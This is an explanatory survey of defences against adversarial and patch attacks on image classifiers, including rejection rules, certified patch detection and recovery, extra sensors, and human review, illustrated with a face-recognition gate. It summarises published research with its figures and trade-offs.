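With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, the ramp's penalty for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is unaltered, 0.56 if the attacker changed it by 2/255, 0.25 at 4/255 and 0 at 8/255. Both functions treat rejecting an unaltered image as no better than giving a wrong label. This is harsh compared with the earlier gate example, where the invented penalties made a wrong label fifty times as bad as such a rejection.

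Because the penalty for rejecting an input differs between applications, Chen and colleagues also measure error as a curve over α, from 0 to 1. At each α, they count as errors all accepted wrong labels for changes up to ε and all rejections of changes up to αε. This gives robust error with detection at α = 0 and standard robust error at α = 1. For any rejection penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the change grows, the total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve, so a developer can measure the curve once and apply different penalties later.

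### A band around the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues prove that rejection can help even when it is penalized, using the distance rule that Laidlaw and Feizi had proposed. For a classifier with two labels, they reject every image within δε of the decision boundary.

If ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.25, the band of rejected images extends 2/255 on either side of the boundary. Consider an untampered image that has the right label and lies 6/255 from the boundary. If the attacker changes it by less than 4/255, it stays outside the band and keeps its label. A larger change can push it into the band, where the system rejects it. Even the maximum change of 8/255 moves it only to the far edge of the band, 2/255 past the boundary, so the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted. Without the band, any change of more than 6/255 could have given the image a wrong label.

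An image that starts 5/255 from the boundary has no such protection. The attacker can move it 3/255 past the boundary and out of the band, so the system accepts the wrong label.

If all images have the right label and lie at least 6/255 from the boundary, the total robust loss is therefore zero for any step cost with α₀ of ½ or less. For other data, the theorem gives a limit. The error at point α on the curve is at most the standard robust error of the original classifier at a budget of

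max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

In the example, this budget is 6/255 for every α up to ½, so the band has the same effect as cutting the attacker's budget by a quarter. At α = 1, where forced rejections count in full, the budget is 10/255, and the system may do worse than it would with no band. Chen and colleagues show that no other rule can improve on this limit in the worst case. A band helps if rejecting heavily altered images carries little penalty, but otherwise it can do harm.

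### CPR step by step

No one can compute the exact distance to the boundary in a deep network, so Chen and colleagues approximate the rule with a method called CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection). It can sit on top of any classifier, though they recommend an adversarially trained one. For each incoming image, CPR does the following:

1. The classifier labels the image.
2. A search changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes this label less likely.
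3. If the result is further from the incoming image than a set radius, the search pulls it back within the radius.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, the classifier labels the result.
5. If the two labels differ, the system rejects the image. Otherwise it returns the label.

In effect, the system attacks its own input and rejects it if a weak attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used ten repetitions and a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), which they chose so that CPR rejected around 5% of correctly labelled untampered images. Ten repetitions take ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes for the labels.

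They then ran two sets of attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each collection. The first set was meant to produce altered images that get the same wrong label before and after CPR's search, so that the system accepts them. The second was meant to produce altered images that the system rejects. An attack counted as successful if any method in the set worked. A standard battery of attacks reduced CPR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.5%, while the best attack designed with knowledge of CPR reduced it to 57.2%.

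The table shows the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 under the full set of attacks, where lower is better. The budget is 8/255 except in the last column.

| Method | Charge only for rejecting untampered images | Step cost, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp cost, t = 2 | Ramp cost, t = 2, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ordinary confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
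| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.887 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.787 |

CPR reduced the loss by about 0.07 compared with a confidence threshold on the same type of network. Rectified confidence did slightly worse than ordinary confidence, so the small gain that Pang and colleagues measured did not appear in this comparison. The training methods also differ between those two rows, but Chen and colleagues' version of ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold also scored 0.500.

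The step column is less informative about practical attacks than it appears. With α₀ = 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, it penalizes rejection only for changes of up to 0.4/255, which is less than one colour level and would be lost when the image is saved in an ordinary file. CCAT's score of 1.000 is still a bad sign, because it means that even changes this small did damage on every test image. The ramp is the better guide to forced rejections because it also penalizes rejection for changes large enough to be saved in a file.

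CPR did worse than TRADES with a confidence threshold on MNIST with the training budget of 0.3 and the same ramp, with a loss of 0.130 compared with 0.075. Small and medium changes to MNIST digits are easy to label correctly, and CPR rejected too many of the larger changes. When the attacker exceeded the training budget by using 0.4, the confidence threshold failed on every image, while CPR's loss rose only to 0.208.

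Even with its gain on CIFAR-10, CPR also scored well below the best classifier in Bunzel's collection, which kept the correct label on 75.28% of images at the same budget without rejecting any, compared with 57.1% for CPR. Chen and colleagues used a small network and different attacks, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods. Still, they are another reason to improve a weak classifier before adding a rejection rule.

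### Forcing a rejection

To measure the curve, Chen and colleagues wrote attacks on availability, which make the system reject images it would otherwise label correctly. One method lowers the classifier's confidence until CPR's search can easily flip the label. Another looks directly for an altered image whose label changes during the search.

The ends of the curve show how often this works, and the table below gives them for CPR with TRADES. The first column of figures is the share of images for which the system labels the untampered version correctly and the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted. The second is the share for which he also can't force a rejection within the budget. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

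| Images | Budget | No accepted wrong label | No forced rejection either |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.1% | 45.9% |

The attacker can force a rejection on about 11% of CIFAR-10 images where he can't cause a wrong label, and on about 95% of such images on MNIST. The second column shows results for only the single strongest forcing attack, so its true figures may be even lower. CPR almost never accepts a wrong digit on MNIST, but an attacker with this budget can make it reject almost any digit.

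The total robust loss barely reflects this, because the ramp assigns almost no loss to rejecting changes close to the full budget. That is reasonable for judging whether the classifier could have been expected to do better, but less so when an attacker on the cable wants to lock Anna Berg out. She waits just as long whether he altered her picture by 2/255 or 8/255, so he may as well use the full budget.

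A fixed penalty for each forced rejection would fit the gate better. If the penalty for a rejection is 2% of that for a wrong label, as in the earlier example, forced rejections add only about 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 43% on CIFAR-10, but 1.9 points to a loss of 4.2% on MNIST. So forced rejection matters most when the system is good at avoiding wrong labels, or when a rejection itself carries a large penalty. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a speed limit sign and needs a person to adjust the speed.

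An attacker can get images rejected without altering them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues in which an outsider plants doctored examples in the training data. The trained system then sends many inputs to the fallback, which makes the system less available or more dependent on costly human help. CPR's consistency rule doesn't protect against this, because the attacker has changed the classifier that the rule relies on.

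### When the operator misuses rejection

The operator can also have a reason to force rejections. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without risking a discrimination case by refusing them openly. It makes its model report low confidence for them, rejects the predictions as "uncertain" and sends the applicants into a review so burdensome that many give up.

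Their attack, Mirage, shows that this is easy to build. The operator trains a classifier normally, then continues training it with two goals. For most inputs, the classifier should still give the right label with high confidence. For the chosen group, it should spread probability almost evenly over all labels, with a small bonus for the right one. With 20 labels and a bonus of 0.15, the right label should get a probability of about 0.19 and each of the others about 0.04. The classifier still picks the right label, but any reasonable confidence threshold rejects the prediction.

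Rabanser and colleagues took a classifier that sorts face photographs from the UTKFace dataset into 12 age groups and lowered its confidence only for white men, who made up about 23% of the data. Accuracy for this group was 61.68% before and 61.75% after, and overall accuracy also barely changed. On CIFAR-100, they lowered the confidence of a classifier with 20 broad categories only on willow trees, which it still labelled correctly 92% of the time. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong in either case.

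The auditor can detect the manipulation by comparing confidence with accuracy. A classifier that reports 19% confidence should be right about 19% of the time, and this one was right far more often. The proposed audit groups reference images by reported confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. In the group that contained the willows, the gap was 58 percentage points.

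An operator could cheat by reporting invented confidence values or by running a different model for the auditor. Confidential Guardian therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator commits to one model and then proves, while keeping the model secret, that the reported values came from that model and that every gap is below an agreed limit.

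The audit finds the manipulation only if the reference images include enough members of the affected group, and detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed them. A large gap can also come from careless training, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent. For the UTKFace model, the audit would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image. At that rate, auditing with 1,000 faces would take almost four days and transfer more than a terabyte.

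It also examines only the classifier's confidence, so it does not cover systems that use a separate detector to reject inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector has a separate threshold for each label, so a dishonest operator could lower the threshold for "Anna Berg" and have the gate reject her most mornings without changing the classifier. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare false alarm rates between people, using the same detector and thresholds as the gate.

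## Running an automatic second check

If a system rejects every flagged image, the operator must use a fallback each time, even though the classifier labeled many of those images correctly. A second check is meant to accept the correctly labeled images without also accepting the attacks. It can examine the same pixels in a different way or collect new evidence, such as another photograph.

A second check examines the same pixels, so it can only succeed if they still contain enough information to work out the right label. They usually do. A sticker leaves the rest of Anna Berg's face unchanged, and a guard would still recognise her after a change of 8/255 across the whole picture. But it is hard to write a program that recovers the label even when the attacker knows how the program works.

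The classifier, the detector and the check together form one program that takes an image and returns a label or a rejection. An attacker can target the whole program at once, and any limit on programs of this type applies to it, however many checks the operator adds.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proved a limit of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose one team claims that its classifier keeps the right label on 90% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255. A second team claims 90% at 8/255 for a classifier with a detector. The second team measures robust error with detection, which counts rejecting an untampered image as an error but allows the system to reject altered ones.

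Most researchers in 2022 would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier at 4/255 reached about 79%. The second claim sounds more believable, since spotting an attack seems easier than seeing through it. Tramèr showed that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the computing time needed. The second team's system can be turned into a classifier as follows:

1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it returns a label, use that label.
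2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of the image for a version that the system accepts, and use the label of that version.
3. If there is no such version, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of Anna, and an attacker changes the photograph by 4/255. If the system accepts the altered photograph, the label must be correct, because the change is smaller than 8/255. If the system rejects it, the search has at least one accepted image to find within 4/255, namely the original photograph.

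The search might find an image other than the original first. That image is at most 4/255 from the altered photograph, which is at most 4/255 from the original, so it is within 8/255 of the original, where the system accepts only the right label. In general, a detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, with at least the same accuracy. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

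The search is impractical as a second check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can move by up to four steps in either direction, so there can be up to 9^3072 candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A program could follow the detector's gradients instead of trying every candidate, but with a deep network it might not find an accepted image even if one exists.

The proof can still help test whether a published result is plausible. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already produce classifiers that label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they are less robust on new images. If extra computing time doesn't help much, a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier is suspicious. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows for certain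 whether computing time could help.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of 2022. Most papers reported error rates rather than robust accuracy, so he used the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (error on untampered images + false alarm rate + share of attacks missed)

A CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and others published in 2021 had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at an L2 budget of 4. Under the bound, this implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Raghuram's team had used adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak. Most of the other detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

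The same test applies to the rejection methods described earlier. CPR's 57.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57.1% at 4/255. This is well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached, so the result is believable. The benchmark for this comparison has probably changed since 2022. The proof also works in reverse, so Bunzel's best classifier, which kept 75.28% of labels at 8/255, would give a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255.

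In the reverse direction, the system rejects an image if any version within ε/2 gets a different label. CPR resembles a quick, approximate form of this rule with a smaller radius. Under the rule, the system also rejects untampered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so accuracy on untampered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. Tramèr cites a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255.

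A second check that always returns a label is itself a classifier, so it has to withstand the attacker's full perturbation budget. If the check can still reject inputs, the operator can expect at best the accuracy that classifiers achieve at half that budget. This gain is worth having, but even a well-designed check on the same pixels is still subject to the limits of robust classification.

### Masking one region at a time

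Tramèr's proof doesn't cover patch attacks. It relies on distances that add up, and patches don't behave like that. Two pictures can each differ from a third by one sticker and differ from each other by two. Patches also leave most of the image intact, which makes a much more practical check possible:

1. Choose the largest patch to defend against, and a set of masks such that any patch of that size, wherever it is, lies completely under at least one mask.
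2. Make one copy of the image for each mask, with the region under the mask blanked out.
3. Classify every copy.
4. Flag the image if any copy gets a different label from the unmasked image.

The masks can overlap, so the system doesn't need one for every possible patch position. For images n pixels wide and patches p pixels wide, k masks in each direction are enough if each one is p + s − 1 pixels wide, where s is (n − p + 1)/k rounded up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks in each direction, s is 33, so 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels cover every patch position.

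The check works because one of the masks must hide the whole sticker. The copy with that mask is identical to the untampered image under the same mask, so the attacker has no influence over its label. If every masked copy of the untampered image gets the right label, then at least one masked copy of the tampered image does too, whatever sticker the attacker adds. If the sticker gives the unmasked image a wrong label, that label differs from the masked copy's label, and the system flags the image.

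Certified detection is a proof that the system will flag every harmful patched version of a given image, up to the stated patch size. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Researchers test labelled images against the condition for this proof and report the share that satisfy it.

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduces the computation needed for masking. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, ran the network again for every masked copy of the picture, which was too slow for large pictures. PatchGuard++ extracts the network's internal features once and masks those instead. Each feature depends on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels, so a sticker can corrupt only a limited block of features. On CIFAR-10, Minority Reports needed about 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++.

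PatchGuard++ also counts a disagreement only if the classifier's confidence in its label for the masked copy is above a threshold τ. This avoids some false alarms, but an image now gets the guarantee only if every masked copy is labeled correctly with confidence above τ. Xiang and Mittal tested patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the share of images with a guarantee from 28.0% to 39.0%, but reduced accuracy on untampered images from 62.9% to 60.9%. Ordinary classifiers label more than 80% of these images correctly, so the restricted network saves time but loses a lot of accuracy.

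### Two rounds of masking

A flag from this check still leaves the system without a label. Certified recovery is the stronger guarantee that the system will return the correct label despite any patch up to the stated size. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, achieve it with a second round of masking, which they can add to any image classifier:

1. Classify all 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, return it.
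2. Otherwise, find the most common label and set aside each copy that got a different one.
3. Take one of these dissenting copies and apply each of the 36 masks to it in turn, so that each new copy has two masked regions.
4. If all the new copies get the same label as the dissenting copy, return that label. If not, discard the dissenting copy and try the next one.
5. If no dissenting copy passes, return the most common label from the first round.

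Suppose an intruder's sticker makes 33 copies come out as "Anna Berg", two as "unknown" and one as "Carl Lind". In the two "unknown" copies, the mask hides the sticker, so when the system adds another mask to either of them, all 36 new copies still come out as "unknown". The system then returns that label. In the "Carl Lind" copy, the sticker is still visible. One of the new masks hides it and changes the label to "unknown", so the system discards the copy.

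Xiang and colleagues prove that this check always returns the right label for an image whose untampered version is labeled correctly under every pair of masks. The masked copies can't all get the same wrong label in the first round, because at least one mask hides the sticker and produces the right label. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the added masks always hides the sticker and breaks the agreement. The system also can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because the copy with the sticker hidden would have differed from that majority in the first round and passed the second.

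On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of untampered images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of classifier without the defence. It guaranteed the correct label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and took an average of 672.4 ms per image. Using fewer, larger masks reduced the time to 78.8 ms but lowered the guaranteed share to 44.3%. If the labels for the masked copies disagree, PatchCleanser may need up to 1,296 runs of the classifier instead of 36, so an attacker can also slow the system down.

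The guarantee depends on the assumed size and shape of the patch, and it doesn't cover a patch larger than the operator planned for. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee recovery for 46.1% of images with a 64 × 64 patch, which covers about 8% of the image, and for 20.5% with a patch half as wide and half as high as the image. In a test on 500 images, allowing any rectangle that covered up to 1% of the image, rather than only a square, cut the guaranteed share from 68.2% to 49.8%.

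Detection is easier to guarantee than recovery. With the same masks and 2% patches, Minority Reports reached a detection guarantee for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images. However, an attacker can still force rejections by making it flag every image, which leaves the system without labels. Its advantage over PatchCleanser also came with lower accuracy on untampered images. When Xiang and colleagues set it to match PatchCleanser's accuracy of around 84% on those images, the two methods had guarantees for about the same share of images.

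### When the flag and the recovered label conflict

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *CrossCert* that using the first round of masking as the detector and the second as the repair creates a conflict. The detection rule flags an image whenever the masked copies disagree, which is also the only case in which PatchCleanser needs its second round. The detector therefore flags exactly the images that need recovery, whether or not the recovered label is right.

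The second round is useless if the operator rejects every flagged input, but always trusting the recovered label makes the flag useless. Neither policy distinguishes a successful recovery from a failed one.

CrossCert gets a separate signal by running two different types of recovery method and comparing their labels. One is a slightly altered version of PatchCleanser. The other cuts the image into small pieces, classifies each piece and takes a vote. A patch can touch at most Δ pieces, so it can move at most Δ votes from the right label to a wrong one. If the right label leads by more than 2Δ votes, no patch can overturn the result. With Δ = 2, for example, a patch can at worst turn a vote of five to none into three to two.

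The system returns PatchCleanser's label and flags the image if the two methods disagree or if PatchCleanser reaches its last step, where it returns the majority label only as a fallback. The altered version retests every masked copy, not just the dissenting ones, so that an image with guaranteed recovery never reaches that step.

If both methods guarantee the same label for an image, then no single patch within the limit can change the label or raise a flag that gets the image rejected. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification, and they achieved it for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images. Most detectors can't rule out a forced rejection on any image. Both methods are slow, so certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 41 hours, or about three seconds per image.

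### HiCert's alert path and silent path

Another way to make flags useful is to focus on the unflagged images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends flagged images to the fallback along an alert path and uses the classifications of unflagged images directly, along a silent path. The aim is to make the silent path reliable enough that a checkpoint, for example, could reduce its scrutiny of people whose images aren't flagged.

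PatchCensor, a 2023 detector by Huang, Ma and Li, uses the basic rule of flagging an image if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked one. Its guarantee doesn't cover an image if even one mask changes the label. It also protects only against changes in the label, not against labels that were wrong to begin with. For example, if the classifier mistakes a stranger for Anna but gives some masked copies a different label, the system flags him. He can come back with a sticker that makes the classifier label those copies as Anna too, and the system then accepts the wrong label without flagging it.

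Zhou and colleagues' system, HiCert, flags an image if any masked copy gets a different label. It also flags the image if any masked copy gets the same label with confidence below τ. This second rule is almost the opposite of PatchGuard++, which ignores masked copies with low confidence.

The guarantee now covers any image for which every wrong label on a masked copy has confidence below τ. One of the masks hides the attacker's sticker, so its copy is the same as it was before the attack. If that copy's label is right, it differs from the attacker's wrong label, which raises a flag. If the copy's label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which raises a flag even if the label matches the attacker's.

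The next table shows the effect on untampered ImageNet images. The classifier labels 82.5% of them correctly, and the guarantee covers patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The last column gives the share of all images with both a correct label and a guarantee.

| Rule | Correctly labelled images flagged | Mislabelled images not flagged | Accuracy on the silent path | Correct label with guaranteed detection |
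|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | 16.0% | 37.9% | 91.3% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 25.6% | 21.3% | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 48.6% | 6.1% | 97.5% | 82.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 83.4% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% |

The last column overstates how well HiCert would work for its users. At τ = 0.8, HiCert flags nearly half of the images that have a correct label and a guarantee, even when nobody has tampered with them. The share of images that are guaranteed, correctly labelled and unflagged drops from 69.3% under the basic rule to 42.4%. The false alarm rate, which also counts mislabelled images, rises from about 24% to about 57%.

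Per 100 untampered images, HiCert at τ = 0.8 raises about 32 more flags than the basic rule and lets through 5.5 fewer wrong labels. If the system rejects everything on the alert path, HiCert is the better choice when a wrong label is more than about six times as harmful as a rejection, even if nobody ever attacks. A plain confidence threshold might remove many of the same mistakes with less computation, but it would offer no guarantee against patches.

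At τ = 0.8, the accuracy of HiCert's silent path is just below the 98% required in the earlier gate example. At τ = 0.9, it meets that requirement, but the system rejects five out of six correct labels.

Besides the proof, Zhou and colleagues ran an actual patch attack. In one ImageNet test, HiCert at τ = 0.8 caught every harmful version the attack produced for 94% of images, while the basic rule did so for 67.2%. HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks, and as little as 0.02 seconds with fewer. The published figure for the original PatchCensor is 0.92 seconds.

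### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

The guarantees so far describe untampered images with known labels. A developer can use them to report that recovery will work on 62.1% of ImageNet, but not to tell whether it has worked on the flagged picture at the gate. The operator would much rather have a certificate for that picture.

PatchCleanser's condition can't provide a guarantee after a successful attack. Without a known label, the system would have to test whether every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked picture. The sticker gives the unmasked picture the wrong label. If the classifier would have labelled the untampered picture correctly under every pair of masks, the copies that hide the sticker get the right label, so the test fails.

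Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, solve this by using different numbers of masks for different situations:

- If every copy with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked picture, the system returns that label.
- If not, it looks for a single mask after which two more masks never change the label. If it finds one, it treats the picture as having one patch and returns the label of that masked copy.
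- If this also fails, it assumes that there are two patches and looks for a pair of masks after which two more never change the label.
- As a last resort, it returns the original label.

The system issues a certificate only in the first two cases, and only if the label also stays the same when one more mask is applied. The certificate proves that no further change to any one patch-sized region could alter the returned label. Removing the attacker's sticker is one such change, so the system must have returned the label it would have given the untampered picture.

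This check comes as close as any in this section to answering the operator's question, but its certificate is valid only if the picture has at most one patch and the patch is no larger than planned for. Even then, the certificate guarantees only the label that the system would have given without the attack, so if the system would have mistaken the intruder for Anna anyway, the check can certify that mistake.

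Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures and compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The figures for untampered pictures come from the ordinary test set.

| Patch width | System | Right label on untampered pictures | Right label on attacked pictures | Right label and certificate on pictures that fool the plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 67.6% | 0% |
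| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 62.2% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE recovers more labels, but doesn't tell the operator which ones to trust. With MRCert, an operator could use the certified labels and send everything else to the fallback. For successful attacks with a 16-pixel patch, this would give the correct label in about a third of cases. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is too slow to run on every frame from a car, but probably acceptable for an occasional flagged face at a gate.

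### What repairs cost on untampered images

Other defences try to find the patch, cover or smooth it, and classify the repaired picture. This needs far fewer runs of the classifier than trying every mask. Early versions relied on rules of thumb about what a patch looks like. Xiang and Mittal note that adaptive attackers later defeated two of these defences, digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing. An attacker who knows how the system finds patches can design one that it misses.

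Even a repair guaranteed to cover the patch may damage an untampered picture. Zhou and colleagues looked at images that HiCert failed to certify even at a high threshold and found two main causes. Some pictures showed two objects, and hiding one made the classifier name the other. In others, the mask hid a feature that identified the object. At the gate, a mask over the eyes could do this to an untampered photograph.

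The value of a repair depends on how many attacked images get their correct label back and how many untampered images lose theirs. PatchCleanser does unusually well on untampered images, with accuracy on ImageNet only 0.9 percentage points below the plain classifier's. If attacks are rare, even that small loss can outweigh the benefit of correcting attacked images.

In the earlier example, with 100 attacks per million images, 0.08% of flagged images are real attacks, or 80 in every 100,000. If the attacks are patches no larger than the size PatchCleanser was set up for, it would restore the right label on about 50 of those 80 images but lose the right label on about 900 of the others. It would restore more labels than it loses only if more than about 1.4% of flagged images were attacks. The real threshold is probably higher, because flagged images tend to be harder to classify than average,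 so masking would make more of them lose their right labels.

Since an attacker's label usually does more harm than an accidental one, preventing 50 break-ins may still justify mislabeling 900 employees. The operator could also reject an image whenever the repaired label differs from the original. This would keep most of the damaged labels out of use, but it would also reject every successfully repaired attack. CrossCert has another form of this conflict.

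### Checking with another frame or sensor

A new photograph can provide information that the first one lacks. Zhou and colleagues noticed that HiCert often flagged one image but not a very similar one, and they suggested taking a few photographs in quick succession to settle doubtful cases. They did not test this, but their error rates give an idea of what it could achieve.

Suppose the system takes three photographs of each person, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 makes independent errors on each. If the system accepts a label when at least one photograph is unflagged, the share of correct labels it withholds falls from 48.6% to 11.5%. However, the share of wrong labels it accepts rises from 6.1% to 17.2%, because a mislabelled person has three chances to get through. If at least two photographs must be unflagged, the system accepts only 1.1% of wrong labels but still withholds about 48% of correct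 ones.

Errors on successive frames are rarely independent. If Anna is standing in low sun, she will still be standing in it a moment later. For two checks that each fail with probability e, the probability that both fail is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With e at 5%, both fail in 0.25% of cases if they are independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 1.7%, almost seven times as much, and with a correlation of 1, the second check contributes nothing.

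An attacker can make errors in the first and second checks more correlated. For example, a sticker on an intruder's cap stays there from one frame to the next, and he can design it to work from several angles. Asking him to take off the cap removes this source of correlation, but doesn't help if someone is tampering with the images on the cable. A second camera helps against such tampering only if it has a separate connection, and it doesn't help against a sticker that both cameras can see.

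A second sensor that measures a different property is harder to fool with the same trick. A printed pattern can greatly change the colours in a photograph while hardly changing the shape that a depth camera measures. The attacker then has to find a second trick that works at the same time as the first. The two sensors' errors are still not fully independent, because fog or a scarf could affect both. An operator who measures the correlation between these errors only on ordinary days will underestimate it.

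Capturing extra frames also takes time, though often less than analysing one frame thoroughly. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new one every 33 ms. PatchCleanser needs 672 ms in its more accurate setting, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres. The same car travels about two metres in the time HiCert needs. Xiang and colleagues suggest running their defence on only some frames of a video, which saves computing time but leaves the frames between them unprotected.

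If two sensors disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. A gate can stay shut and call the guard. But a car that reads a speed limit of 70 from one camera and 30 from another has to choose a speed before the conflict is resolved, and the lower one is usually safer.

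## Sending flagged images to a person

A guard who looks at a flagged picture has to be a robust classifier, just like an automatic check on the same pixels. People already come close to this, but how close depends on how long they look, what they are looking at and what the system asks them.

### What people see in an altered image

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, altered photographs to mislead a group of neural networks and then showed the photographs to people. When participants named what was in a picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16/255, twice the usual limit. In a harder test, 50 people had unlimited time to decide whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, with changes of up to 32/255. They got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% for control pictures that carried the same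 pattern upside down.

The patterns do have some effect on people. In another experiment, participants saw two versions of a picture, for instance one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2/255, their choices matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to build the attack matched it 85.3% of the time.

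People do worse when they are rushed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each picture for about 63 ms, then a flickering pattern that cut off further processing. Of 35 participants shown cats and dogs, 29 classified the attacked pictures less accurately than the unaltered ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same experiment, estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control.

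Larger visible disturbances may not reduce people's accuracy much either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test with geometric patterns laid over photographs from ten categories. The human participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of most networks often dropped sharply, starting at the easiest level. The test was small, though, with six people looking at 25 pictures per level.

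An adversarially trained network may not be a good substitute for the person. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures, each optimised so that two robust classifiers would confidently give it different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it about half the time.

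The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so one of them always matches the person's choice and their average agreement has to be 50%. That result therefore counts less against them than it seems to. A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to generate the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so a person adds something that another robust network doesn't.

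A human reviewer would be no help with some altered pictures, because people misread them too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) includes pictures that were altered by no more than 8/255 to fool one robust model. Observers overwhelmingly saw one altered house as a road and consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain.

People are also much worse at noticing small alterations than at naming objects. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people each looked at 50 bird photographs and judged whether someone had altered them. They did poorly with changes of 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted most changes of 4/255 and over 80% of changes of 8/255. Four out of five pictures were altered, so a guard who rarely sees an attack would probably do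 worse. It makes more sense to ask the guard who is in the picture than whether the picture is an attack.

### Strangers' faces and the label on the screen

Most of these experiments used animals and everyday objects rather than faces. A guard who has worked with Anna Berg for years will recognise her easily, but a new guard has to compare a stranger with a staff photograph. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern face recognition systems are often much better at such comparisons than the average person. The new guard may therefore make more mistakes than the classifier on ordinary pictures, and the guard's check is useful mainly because the attack was built to fool the classifier.

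That advantage shrinks if the guard copies the classifier's answer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which participants compared two faces while the screen showed the verdict of a fictitious algorithm. The verdict was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. People were less accurate when the verdict was wrong, even though the instructions were to ignore it. According to the paper, time pressure makes people rely on the machine more.

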